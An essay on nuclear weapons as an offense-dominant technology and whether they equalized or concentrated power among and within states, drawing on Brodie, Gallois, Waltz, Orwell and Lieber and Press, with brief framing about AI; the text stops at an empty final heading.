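# Nuclear weapons as an offense-dominant technology that equalized power, and what the case implies for AI

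## What nuclear weapons did to attack and defense

Nuclear weapons are explosives that get their energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) or fusing light ones. The United States tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. Nine states now have them. They are the standard example of an offense-dominant technology, one where doing harm takes far fewer resources than preventing it. After eighty years of work, no country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack.

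The effect on the distribution of power is less clear. States with small arsenals appear to have deterred great powers, though a weapon that nobody can stop might be expected to favor whoever has the most of it. Scholars still disagree about whether the bomb mainly helped the weak or the strong. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because AI may also make attack easier than defense, and nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for that.

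### Two definitions and two tests

Scholars of international relations call the relation between attack and defense the offense-defense balance. Under one standard definition from the 1970s, the offense has the advantage when a state can more easily beat its neighbor's army and seize its land than hold on to its own. The balance depends on both cost and timing, and one can favor the offense while the other favors the defense. How much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack affects how hard the two will race to arm. Whether a state does better to strike first or to wait, given the forces already in place, affects how dangerous a crisis becomes.

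In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) answered critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They proposed defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on its army. If an invader would need $30 billion worth of forces to take territory, the ratio is 3 and the defender is well placed. If $5 billion would be enough, the ratio is 0.5 and the defender is vulnerable.

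Both definitions are about land, which was enough for most of history because an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do as it liked with the cities behind it. Nuclear weapons require a separate comparison between the cost of destroying a city and the cost of saving one. They favor the attacker in that comparison more heavily than any earlier weapon, but the result for territory is close to the reverse. An invader facing a nuclear-armed defender may have enough tanks to win and still stand to lose its own cities, so no amount of spending on tanks makes the conquest worth attempting. Some theorists therefore treat nuclear weapons as equivalent to a strong defensive advantage because they are considering territory, while others call them the extreme case of offense because they are considering cities.

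Nuclear weapons also cannot occupy territory. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a Yale volume that set out the logic of deterrence within months of Hiroshima, noted that distance would still matter a great deal if an attacker wanted to follow its bombs with an invasion. *Brodie at the Beginning* (Krepon, 2014) cites a related remark from the published book that a nation that had made reasonable preparations would not inevitably surrender after the first blow. The claim that the bomb is offense-dominant is therefore about destruction, and it leaves open whether an attacker can turn destruction into control.

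### The weapons

A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Brodie and colleagues used a figure of 20,000 tons, or 20 kilotons, for the fission bombs of 1945, though later estimates put the Hiroshima bomb nearer 15. Thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion reaction, arrived in 1952. Yields of hundreds of kilotons are now common, and the largest test, by the Soviet Union in 1961, reached about 50 megatons.

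The jump from kilotons to megatons made less difference than one might expect, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy. A weapon a thousand times as powerful reaches about ten times as far and covers about a hundred times the area. The first bombs were also already big enough to destroy cities. By the Yale group's account, the Hiroshima bomb totally destroyed about four square miles and did substantial damage over some twenty-seven. The group estimated that one to ten such bombs would destroy any city in the world, and that ten would be enough to turn all 365 square miles of New York into a disaster area. Since one bomb would destroy a small city, fifty times the power would add nothing there.

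Bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles deliver most of these weapons over long distances. Bombers are slow and their crews can turn back, but an enemy may destroy them on the ground. Land-based missiles, kept in concrete silos or on mobile launchers, travel between continents in about half an hour. Submarines are very hard for an enemy to find underwater.

### Why shooting down most of the bombers used to be enough

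Before 1945 an air force could not destroy a large country's cities in one raid. It had to attack repeatedly, which it could do only if most of its aircraft survived each raid. Brodie and colleagues put the required survival rate at roughly 90 percent, but warned that the true figure depends on how fast a country can replace planes and crews and on what the damage is worth. Because losses compound, a defense that let nine bombers in ten through could still win the campaign by attrition. A force of 1,000 bombers that loses a tenth of its strength on every raid, with no replacements, has about 350 left after ten raids and about 120 after twenty.

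The atomic bomb made each bomber far more destructive and extended the range of existing aircraft. Some American air force officers played down the new weapon by observing that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. The Yale group agreed, but replied that the 500 or more bombers needed for that job could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time if each carried an atomic bomb. Because a single flight could do so much damage, a commander could also accept losing the plane and its crew. A bomber able to fly 6,000 miles had an effective range of well under 1,500 on ordinary raids, because it had to carry fuel for the return and enough bombs to justify the trip. On a one-way flight with one atomic bomb, it could use nearly all of its 6,000 miles.

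Nuclear weapons also let an attacker succeed despite heavy losses. If a country had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 to land to wreck its enemy's industry, the defense could stop nine in ten and still lose. Against a conventional attack, stopping one in ten could be enough to win. Each bomb was expected to cost about a million dollars, less than two B-17 bombers, which air forces had been willing to lose in large numbers during the war.

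Brodie and colleagues illustrated this with the V-1, a small pilotless German jet aircraft carrying just under a ton of explosive, which Germany launched at London in the summer of 1944. On 28 August, the defense's best day, 101 V-1s approached England. The defenders shot down 97, and only four reached London. If those four had carried atomic bombs, they wrote, "London survivors would not have considered the record good."

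The figures need a small correction. They match those Duncan Sandys, chairman of the cabinet committee on the flying bomb, gave at a press conference ten days later, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Defeat of Flying Bomb*. But Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the defenses, gave lower figures in his official despatch (The London Gazette, 1948): 97 bombs approached, the defenses brought down 90, and four reached London. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, has the same count and credits 65 of the kills to guns, 23 to fighters and 2 to balloons. The interception rate was therefore about 93 percent, not 96. The correction doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on some bombs getting through.

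The rest of the campaign supports the argument better than its best day does. In the first five weeks, according to *The Flying Bomb*, the defenders destroyed fewer than 43 percent of the bombs they observed. They then moved the guns to the coast, where the gunners had a clear field of fire and could use new American radar and shells that burst when they came near the target. The share destroyed rose to 83 percent in the last days. Meanwhile, by Sandys's count, 2,300 bombs hit the London region. The city lost people and houses, but its essential services kept running, so the defenders had time to improve.

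Defense had always depended on reducing the number of missiles that arrived and absorbing the rest. Brodie and colleagues saw that the atomic bomb made absorbing the rest impossible, so a defense would have to stop every missile. They therefore concluded that "No adequate defense against the bomb exists", with little prospect of one in the future.

Senior officers disagreed. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in October 1945 that people had so far been able to devise a counter or defense to every weapon. *The Absolute Weapon* replied that people call a countermeasure an "answer" even when it only blunts the weapon. After the First World War, the British thought they had the answer to the submarine, but a slightly improved submarine helped sink over 23 million tons of shipping in the Second. There was practically no defense against the V-2 rocket. Nimitz may have been right about earlier weapons,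 but a blunted nuclear attack can still destroy a country. Later attempts at missile defense have improved the odds of stopping small attacks but haven't changed that judgment about large ones.

### The arithmetic of interception

A simple model shows how hard it is to stop every warhead. Suppose the defense has a probability *p* of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. If *n* warheads come in, the chance that none arrives is *p*ⁿ, and the expected number of arrivals is *n*(1 − *p*).

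| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 20 arrives | Chance that none of 100 arrives | Expected arrivals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

A defender with a 95 percent chance of stopping each warhead, a better rate than London's on 28 August 1944, has about one chance in three of stopping all 20 warheads in an attack. Against 100 warheads, it has less than one chance in a hundred of stopping them all, and on average five would get through. To have even odds of stopping all 100, it would need a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one.

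Real interceptions are not independent, because a flaw in the radar or a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to affect many at once. For a given average rate, this makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely than the formula implies. In the extreme case, a defense with a 95 percent average would stop everything in 19 attacks out of 20 and nothing in the other. The expected number of arrivals out of 100 would still be five. This would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to risk war, because it would not know beforehand which outcome it would get.

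The attacker can also add warheads. The outcome then depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker spends. If the ratio is above one, an attacker with the same budget can restore its threat faster than the defender can reduce it.

### From defense to deterrence

A country that cannot defend itself by making an attack fail may still be able to deter the attack, by threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gain. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, called it a weapon for aggressors, to which surprise and terror were intrinsic. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter for the Yale volume, answered that this was true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. A state that must fear retaliation gains little from destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before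 it loses its own. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of the military, which had so far been "to win wars," was now to avert them.

A defense of cities has to be almost perfect, but Brodie argued that retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it is enough, or even the belief that there is a good chance. The difficulty of stopping every warhead therefore helps a country that wants to retaliate. If it has 20 warheads left and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one lands.

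However, that country must still have warheads left after a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them. Targeting weapons and command systems rather than cities is called counterforce. A second-strike force consists of weapons that can survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, and submarines are the most familiar example. When two rivals each have such a force, they live in mutual vulnerability, meaning either can devastate the other even after being hit first. Destruction is still far cheaper than protection, but neither side gains by striking first. If one side's weapons would not survive, its rival has a reason to strike first, and so does the vulnerable side if it expects to lose its weapons otherwise.

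Deterrence also differs from compellence, which means using a threat to make another party do something. "Do not cross this border" is a deterrent threat, while "Leave the province you took last year" is a compellent one. The target of a deterrent threat can comply by staying where it is, and may pretend it never meant to move, but the target of a compellent threat has to give something up in public, usually by a deadline. A weapon might work well for one purpose and poorly for the other, so evidence that nuclear weapons protect their owners is not evidence that they let those owners compel others.

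### Two ways cheap destruction could go

The political scientist Frederick Dunn described two opposite prospects in his introduction to the volume by Brodie and colleagues, without choosing between them. Lesser powers might also acquire the bomb, which could upset the entire relation between strong and weak countries. But if every state gave up its bombs and one secretly made more, that state's "opportunities for world dominance would be breath-taking."

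In the first of these cases, the bomb would equalize power by letting a weaker state stop a much stronger one from imposing its will on vital matters, though the two would remain unequal in wealth, armies and most other respects. The reasoning is that the strong state cannot use its extra resources to make itself safe, and that few gains are worth losing even one great city. Brodie leaned toward this view for states that could retaliate. He thought it would make relatively little difference if one had more bombs than the other. The French general Pierre Gallois and the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz later built theories on this point.

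The bomb would concentrate power if it let the leading holder, or a few holders, impose outcomes on everyone else. A rich state can build more weapons and better ways to deliver them, and it can aim them at a weaker rival's few weapons before the rival can use them. The ease of destruction then hurts the weaker state, because its small arsenal is also a target. Brodie also expected rockets to develop at unequal speeds, and thought one power might gain an enormous lead in its ability to use the bomb, at least until its rivals reached a common level beyond which further progress might matter little.

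## The case that the bomb equalized power

France based its national policy on the idea that nuclear weapons could make a weak state safe from a strong one. French strategists called this *le pouvoir égalisateur de l'atome*, the equalizing power of the atom. Generals André Beaufre, Pierre Gallois, Charles Ailleret and Lucien Poirier, who shaped French nuclear doctrine in the 1950s and 1960s, all believed in it, according to Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne, vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024).

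Gallois was its main advocate. In 1953 and 1954, as an air force colonel at NATO headquarters, he worked on plans to use nuclear weapons early and in large numbers against a Soviet invasion. His American superior, General Lauris Norstad, encouraged him to explain the new strategy to French politicians. One night in April 1956, Gallois briefed one of them, Charles de Gaulle, for several hours. De Gaulle returned to power two years later and built a nuclear force outside NATO's control. Gallois (1960) set out the theory in *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire*, which the French defense ministry's library catalogue still describes as the foundation of the country's nuclear strategy.

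### Threatening more than the prize is worth

France could not hope to match the Soviet Union's arsenal or defeat it in a war. Gallois argued that it didn't need to. It only had to be able to do more damage than the conquest of France was worth. Peet (1964), in *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*, explained the reasoning to American readers. The Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry if that would annihilate the United States, but it would hardly pay so much for France. A smaller prize can therefore protect itself with a smaller force. Peet adapted an old American joke about the revolver: God made big nations and little nations, but "Dr. Teller made them all the same size again." (Edward Teller was a physicist who helped design the hydrogen bomb.)

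French planners called this deterrence of the strong by the weak. *France's Nuclear Stance* (Journé, 2011) explains that they compared the damage France could inflict with what was at stake in the conflict, rather than comparing the two sides' forces. During the Cold War they targeted Soviet cities, so the sixty-kiloton yield of the early French bombs was ample. The Soviet Union had far more powerful weapons, but these did not protect Moscow from a French one. France has since shifted its targeting from cities to an enemy's centers of power, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe*.

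One of Gallois's examples was Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in November 1956. He wrote that if the Hungarian government had been able to inflict just three Hiroshimas on the Soviet Union, Moscow would probably have negotiated, and there would have been no repression or occupation. Nobody can test this claim, and it doesn't explain how Hungary could have acquired three bombs, and kept them, with Soviet troops already stationed in the country.

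### A condition for deterrence

A simple inequality captures the argument. The threat of retaliation deters an attack when

*p* × *D* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that retaliation reaches the attacker, *D* is the damage it would do, and *G* is what the attacker would gain, minus the ordinary losses and expenses of the war. The attacker decides based on its own estimate of each.

Suppose a large state is considering seizing a smaller neighbor that has a few nuclear weapons. Its leaders value the conquest at a fifth of one of their own great cities. Their generals estimate a 10 percent chance of retaliation, which would destroy five such cities. The expected loss is half a city, two and a half times the value of the prize, so the attack is a bad bet even though it would probably succeed. With these values, the attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 4 percent.

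The more the leaders value conquering their neighbor, the stronger the neighbor's deterrent must be. If the leaders thought the conquest was worth losing two cities, a 10 percent chance of losing five would no longer deter them. The neighbor would need to raise the chance above 40 percent or threaten more than twenty cities at the same odds.

The condition does not depend on the size of the attacker's arsenal. If the large state goes from 1,000 warheads to 10,000, it can do more harm to its neighbor, but its own cities are no safer. De Gaulle reportedly made the same point. He said that within ten years France would be able to kill 80 million Russians, and that nobody lightly attacks a country that can do that, even if they can kill 800 million French, supposing there were that many.

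Extra warheads help the attacker only if they make retaliation less likely or less destructive. They could make it less likely by lowering any of the three probabilities that make up *p*. The 10 percent in the example could be the product of a 50 percent chance that enough of the neighbor's weapons survive, a 40 percent chance that its government then orders their use, and a 50 percent chance that they get through. Gallois used a similar product, defining the credibility of a deterrent as the value of the military means multiplied by the will to use them, so there is no deterrence if either is zero.

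A larger arsenal might let the attacker destroy more of its neighbor's weapons on the ground, or frighten the neighbor's government out of using the rest. But even halving the chance that the weapons survive would only cut *p* to 5 percent, which is still enough to deter. The attacker gains more if it can also limit the damage from those that survive. If they could destroy only one city, deterrence would require a probability above 20 percent.

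Expected value is a crude guide to how governments decide, and it can understate or overstate how strongly a threat deters them. Most leaders would find a one-in-ten chance of losing five cities more frightening than the arithmetic suggests. But governments have accepted millions of deaths in wars they thought they had to fight, and leaders who expect disaster if they do nothing may take risks they would otherwise refuse. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, imagined a Soviet leadership striking first because it was losing a distant war or facing revolt at home. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that such stories never explain how a nuclear strike on a country able to retaliate would save the regime. That is a good answer to the case of revolt, but a weaker one, as Waltz acknowledged, when leaders believe an enemy is about to attack them. He thought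 other states would take care not to make a nuclear power that desperate.

### Why Waltz thought more was not better

Waltz extended the argument to any country that might acquire the bomb. He reasoned that conventional forces have to fight each other, so their relative strength matters. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer-range guns made older battleships obsolete. A better American nuclear missile does not make a Soviet one obsolete in the same way, because the Soviet missile does not have to defeat it, only to survive and reach a city.

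Waltz therefore held that states should judge a second-strike force in absolute terms, by whether it can do unacceptable damage. Once it can, he wrote, "More is not better if less is enough." At the time, the United States had about ten thousand strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about six thousand. He thought the United States was no better and no worse off than when its advantage had been greater. Comparisons would matter again only if one side came close to being able to disarm the other.

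Waltz also thought that a small number of warheads was enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of a fifth to a quarter of its people and half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such American estimates absurdly high. The ten largest Soviet cities contained about a quarter of both the country's industrial capacity and its urban population, but he thought that threatening fewer of them would be enough. He doubted that any political aim would be worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk when Soviet leaders could not be sure that Moscow wouldn't be destroyed too.

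A government can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks it will probably win, since defeat would usually be slow and limited. Waltz argued that it has to be sure of winning before it attacks a nuclear state. Brodie had thought that a good chance of retaliation would deter an attack, but Waltz thought that even a low chance would, if the retaliation was destructive enough.

Forsyth (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons and Political Behavior*, restated this argument for a world of smaller arsenals. In his example, a single 300-kiloton weapon exploding above Trafalgar Square on a workday would kill about 240,000 people at once. A state with several hundred such weapons could lose half of them to a surprise attack and still strike back more than a hundred times. Forsyth concluded that with nuclear weapons a state's power "tops out quickly." A leader considering a first strike would soon have to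 ask which of their own cities to give up in exchange.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought that real leaders already saw things this way. In his 1969 article *To Cap the Volcano*, he complained that analysts could set "acceptable" damage at tens of millions of lives. For a political leader, he wrote, a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one city would be a catastrophic blunder, ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster without precedent, and a hundred were unthinkable. Bundy was in the White House during the Cuban missile crisis, so his view of how an American president weighed the risk is informed, but it is weaker evidence about a dictator who cares little for the country's cities. Waltz answered that even such rulers want a country left to rule.

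### How a weapon of attack protects the status quo

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, was one of the theorists who treated nuclear weapons as equivalent to a strong defense of territory. He argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that deterrence protects states as armies and fortifications used to, because defenders who cannot repel an attack can still destroy the attacker in return.

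The bomb equalizes power by making both weak and strong states harder to coerce. It protects whoever already holds the territory, because the challenger has to make the first move and take the risk that comes with it. Waltz added that a country ordinarily cares more about keeping its own land than an attacker cares about taking it, so the defender's threat is easier to believe. For the same reasons, a weak nuclear state can't use its bombs to take what others hold. Waltz imagined an Arab state threatening to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank. He argued that nobody would believe the threat, because the state could not carry it out without endangering itself.

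In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, Jervis applied the argument to American policy. Supporters of assured destruction believed that the United States needed only to be able to reliably destroy Soviet cities after absorbing a first strike. Supporters of flexible response wanted ways to use nuclear weapons in more limited attacks. Jervis largely defended assured destruction. He argued that once both sides' cities were vulnerable, superiority no longer guaranteed a decisive victory unless it let one side disarm the other. Critics replied that nobody would believe a threat to destroy cities when carrying it out would be suicidal.

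### Would a weak state really retaliate?

The critics' objection is especially serious for a small state. Journé noted that if France had carried out its strategy, the Soviet reply would have wiped France out. If the threat failed, a French president might see no reason to make things worse by carrying it out, and a Soviet leader might count on that. A Kirkus Reviews writer who reviewed Gallois's book complained that his strategy required diplomacy to be a permanent game of poker.

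Waltz replied to this objection that the attacker decides whether to take the risk, and it cannot sensibly bet its cities on the victim staying calm. He also thought weak states would find it easier than strong ones to make their threats believable, because they would be protecting themselves, not an ally, and could lose a conventional war so quickly that a desperate response would be plausible.

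This kind of deterrence works best when the state's survival is at stake, and poorly for something like a disputed border post. Waltz accepted that deterrence does not cover contested territory, and quoted another scholar who found it hard to imagine Israel "committing national suicide" to hold places such as Hebron. France dealt with this problem by keeping its definition of "vital interests" vague, so that an opponent could not tell how far it was safe to go. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) traces the ideas behind President Macron's offer back to that doctrine.

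Wohlstetter's objection was more practical. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he named Gallois among the many people who assumed that a nuclear balance would be stable automatically, and argued that the requirements for deterrence were stringent. Waltz agreed that some of a state's nuclear force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, that its survival must not depend on firing at the first warning, and that nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority. But he thought these requirements were easy to meet. A small state could hide ten real weapons among ten dummies and let its rivals suspect that it had more.

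### What would still be unequal

The equalizing view is narrower than its name suggests. Waltz did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to create new great powers. When he wrote, the United States produced about a quarter of the world's goods and could afford every kind of military force. Britain and France had the bomb but still depended on American help because their conventional forces were weak. Several small nuclear states could not match a superpower by combining their arsenals either, because no government would trust another with a decision that might destroy its own country.

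The bomb also does nothing for states that lack it, and may make them worse off. Gallois thought a nuclear state could always impose its will on a non-nuclear one unless another nuclear state stopped it. He doubted that any would, since it would be risking its own cities for someone else, so he concluded that every leading state needed its own bomb. Forsyth argued similarly that when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, Western governments could do little militarily against a nuclear power. A few Ukrainian nuclear weapons, he thought, might have made the seizure not worth the risk.

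Gallois's distrust of allies is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, then a small chance that the United States would retaliate on France's behalf should also have been enough. Waltz drew this conclusion, writing that the United States might well respond to a major attack on a NATO country and that this possibility was sufficient. To keep both claims, Gallois would have to show that the chance of American retaliation was close to zero, or at least far below the chance of French retaliation.

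### What has to be true

The equalizing view depends on several facts about the world:

- Weak states can get the bomb. They need fissile material, and they have to get through the years when a stronger rival could destroy their program without fear of a nuclear reply.
- Enough weapons survive a first strike and get past any missile defense. If an attacker can make retaliation improbable enough, the size of the threatened damage stops mattering.
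- The attacker can see that the weapons exist, and expects the victim to know whom to strike. A secret arsenal deters nobody, and neither does one whose owner cannot tell who attacked.
- Leaders regard the loss of a few cities as worse than almost anything they could gain, and believe that a weak state might retaliate even at the cost of its own destruction.
- Nuclear superiority buys little influence in disputes short of war. If weaker nuclear states regularly back down because they would suffer more from escalation, then the size of the attacker's arsenal matters after all.

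## The case that the bomb concentrated power

The equalizing view is about states that already have the bomb. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell asked how hard it was to make one. He thought that if almost anybody could do it, as people had rumored before Hiroshima, small states would become the equals of great ones and governments would lose much of their power over individuals. But President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort. In that case, Orwell expected the bomb to make strong states stronger.

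### Cheap weapons and costly ones

Orwell proposed as a general rule that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the flintlock musket, which almost any country could produce, had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but scores of countries could make them and smugglers could carry them, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Later weapons favored industrial states. By Orwell's count, five countries could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945.

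The bomb could make destruction cheap and still concentrate power because the first bomb cost far more than later ones. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project, while Brodie and his colleagues expected later bombs to cost about a million dollars each. Offense dominance depends on the price of an additional bomb, while Orwell's rule that expensive weapons concentrate power depends on the price of the first. A country that can't afford the first bomb gets no benefit from the low price of later ones.

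Orwell expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world. They would tacitly agree not to use the bomb on one another, and would use it or threaten to use it only against people who could not retaliate. He partly accepted the equalizing view, since he thought the bomb would put its possessors "on a basis of military equality," but he expected everyone else to be worse off. He described the likely result as a permanent "cold war," with fewer large wars and no hope of successful revolt.

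| Orwell's expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years | Held: it tested one in August 1949 |
| Very few countries could make it | Mostly held: nine have it, though Pakistan and North Korea are poor |
| Its possessors would not use it on one another, and large-scale wars would end | Held so far |
| They would use it, or threaten to, against people unable to retaliate | Failed for use, since no state has used one in war since 1945; partly held for threats |
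| Only slow demographic change could upset the balance between the super-states | Failed: the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
| Subject peoples and oppressed classes would lose all power to revolt | Failed |

Orwell's last prediction failed badly. Algeria won its independence in 1962, two years after France's first nuclear test. Vietnamese communists outlasted the United States, and Afghan guerrillas outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1989 popular movements brought down most of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and two years later the Soviet Union collapsed while it still had tens of thousands of warheads. A government has little use for a hydrogen bomb against rebels who live among its own people. Orwell's rule may still hold, because rifles remained the weapon that mattered in these wars, and they were still cheap.

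The bomb may also have hurt rebels by discouraging foreign governments from helping them. Western armies stayed out when Soviet troops entered Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. But the Soviet army was large enough that they might have stayed out anyway.

It is also hard to know whether the bomb caused the long absence of war between great powers. The historian Francis Gavin points out in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2020) that scholars are trying to explain something that never happened, and that there are other credible explanations.

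### A club with a closing date

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament, is the legal basis for dividing the world into holders and non-holders of nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that deadline, and no other country can qualify under this definition.

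Under the treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and only these members must accept international inspections of their nuclear material. Every member promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The rules are hard to change because an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. After 25 years, members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

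The five already had the bomb before the treaty, so the treaty did not create the inequality. It also gives a country that gives up the bomb some assurance that its neighbors will do the same. Four of the nine holders are outside the treaty, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Non-holders have had little success in changing the arrangement. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States wanted the text to rule out an Iranian bomb forever. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the United States and Israel, two nuclear-armed states, for attacking its inspected nuclear facilities. Many non-holders have joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons.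 Its members agreed on a declaration at their first review conference, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported in December, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

Gavin argues that the usual account of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain leaves out how far the two superpowers colluded to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States worked against the nuclear programs of friends as well as enemies, and he suggests it did so partly to avoid being deterred. This is evidence for both sides of the dispute. If the bomb did not equalize power, Washington would have less reason to fear a small state having one. But by keeping most states from getting the bomb, Washington has limited how many can benefit from it.

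Many states without the bomb depend on a nuclear-armed state for protection. American alliances became permanent in the nuclear age, although Waltz expected nuclear weapons to make alliances obsolete. These alliances also gave Washington leverage. In the 1970s, it put its alliance with South Korea in doubt to press Seoul to abandon a secret nuclear weapons program.

### Why the great powers kept competing

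Nuclear-armed states still race to improve their weapons, look for allies and compete over territory. Lieber and Press (2020), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, asked why these states haven't relaxed, as they should be able to if a few survivable weapons are enough.

Lieber and Press start with why the bomb deters at all. They don't think its destructiveness fully explains this, because defeat was often catastrophic long before 1945. When Athens captured Melos in the fifth century BC, it killed the men and enslaved the women and children. American bombers burned 64 of Japan's 66 largest cities before the atomic attacks. Lieber and Press therefore reject Waltz's claim that countries fighting with conventional weapons could expect limited suffering even in defeat. Leaders risked such defeats because they might win, and winners usually escaped the worst. Nuclear weapons let the losing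 side destroy the winner as well, a condition Lieber and Press call stalemate.

Lieber and Press (2021), in a summary for *Statecraft Series*, gave several reasons why nuclear-armed states still can't relax:

- A new arsenal is vulnerable. Even the Soviet Union needed more than a decade of arms racing before it had a secure force.
- Stalemate can end. A rival may develop better sensors and more accurate missiles, so a state has to keep improving its forces to stay where it is.
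- A survivable force may not deter a conventional attack, because a threat to begin a suicidal nuclear war is hard to believe. A state that relies on such threats wants more flexible weapons, and its stronger rival then has a reason to build forces that can neutralize them.

All of this costs money, so rich states have an advantage that the simplest version of the equalizing view leaves out. Lieber and Press expect new nuclear states such as North Korea to face long arms races against opponents who will try to keep the new states' arsenals vulnerable.

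American policy fits this account better than Waltz's. The United States has faced almost no threat of invasion since its Civil War, yet it has spent more on nuclear weapons than any other country, as Gavin noted in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019). After it accepted numerical parity with the Soviet Union, it kept seeking a qualitative lead through more accurate missiles and better ways to find Soviet submarines. Gavin concluded that Washington has persistently resisted the limits nuclear weapons place on its freedom of action.

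But the United States' efforts to escape those limits do not show that it succeeded. Waltz could reply that it wasted its money, and no president has ever attempted a disarming strike. Lieber and Press also concede that there has been no full-scale war between great powers since 1945, and they call nuclear weapons a boon to weaker countries as well as to the strongest. Their argument is good evidence that equality is expensive and insecure, but much weaker evidence that strong states can impose their will on a state whose nuclear force could survive a first strike.

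### Power inside the state

Orwell was wrong that the bomb would make revolt hopeless, but it could still have strengthened governments in other ways. Two American writers have argued that it did so by moving decisions about war from Congress and the public to the president.

In a talk about his book *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills (2010) began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. It operated at 80 sites and spent enormous sums without Congress knowing what the money was for. Earlier presidents had usually given up their emergency powers after a war, but Wills argued that this time the emergency never ended. The government had to keep the bomb's secret, which meant more classified documents, stricter clearances and more surveillance. It also needed bases around the world from which to deliver the bomb.

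Only the president could order the bomb's use. Congress granted this authority in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to a review of Wills's book in the London Review of Books. The justification was that there might be no time to consult anyone during a Soviet attack. Wills thought this reasoning then spread to ordinary wars. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Congress would readily have approved American intervention, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised Truman not to ask, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act instantly.

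Secrecy also made presidents harder to criticize. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that sanctions should have more time to work. According to Wills, Secretary of State James Baker dismissed this opinion because Crowe no longer had clearance to read the cables.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, put more weight on how few people it takes to use the bomb. *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2014) reports her argument that nuclear weapons are "out of ratio" because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. The American constitution restrained war by requiring both a declaration from Congress and enough citizens willing to fight. Soldiers could slow or stop a war by refusing to fight, and Scarry attributes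 the South's defeat in the American Civil War partly to 250,000 desertions. A nuclear attack needs no mass army, so the public cannot stop it this way. In 1974, while facing impeachment, Richard Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes.

Unlike Orwell's essay, this explains how a government that is unable to use nuclear weapons against its own citizens may still need their consent less when it goes to war.

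### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency?

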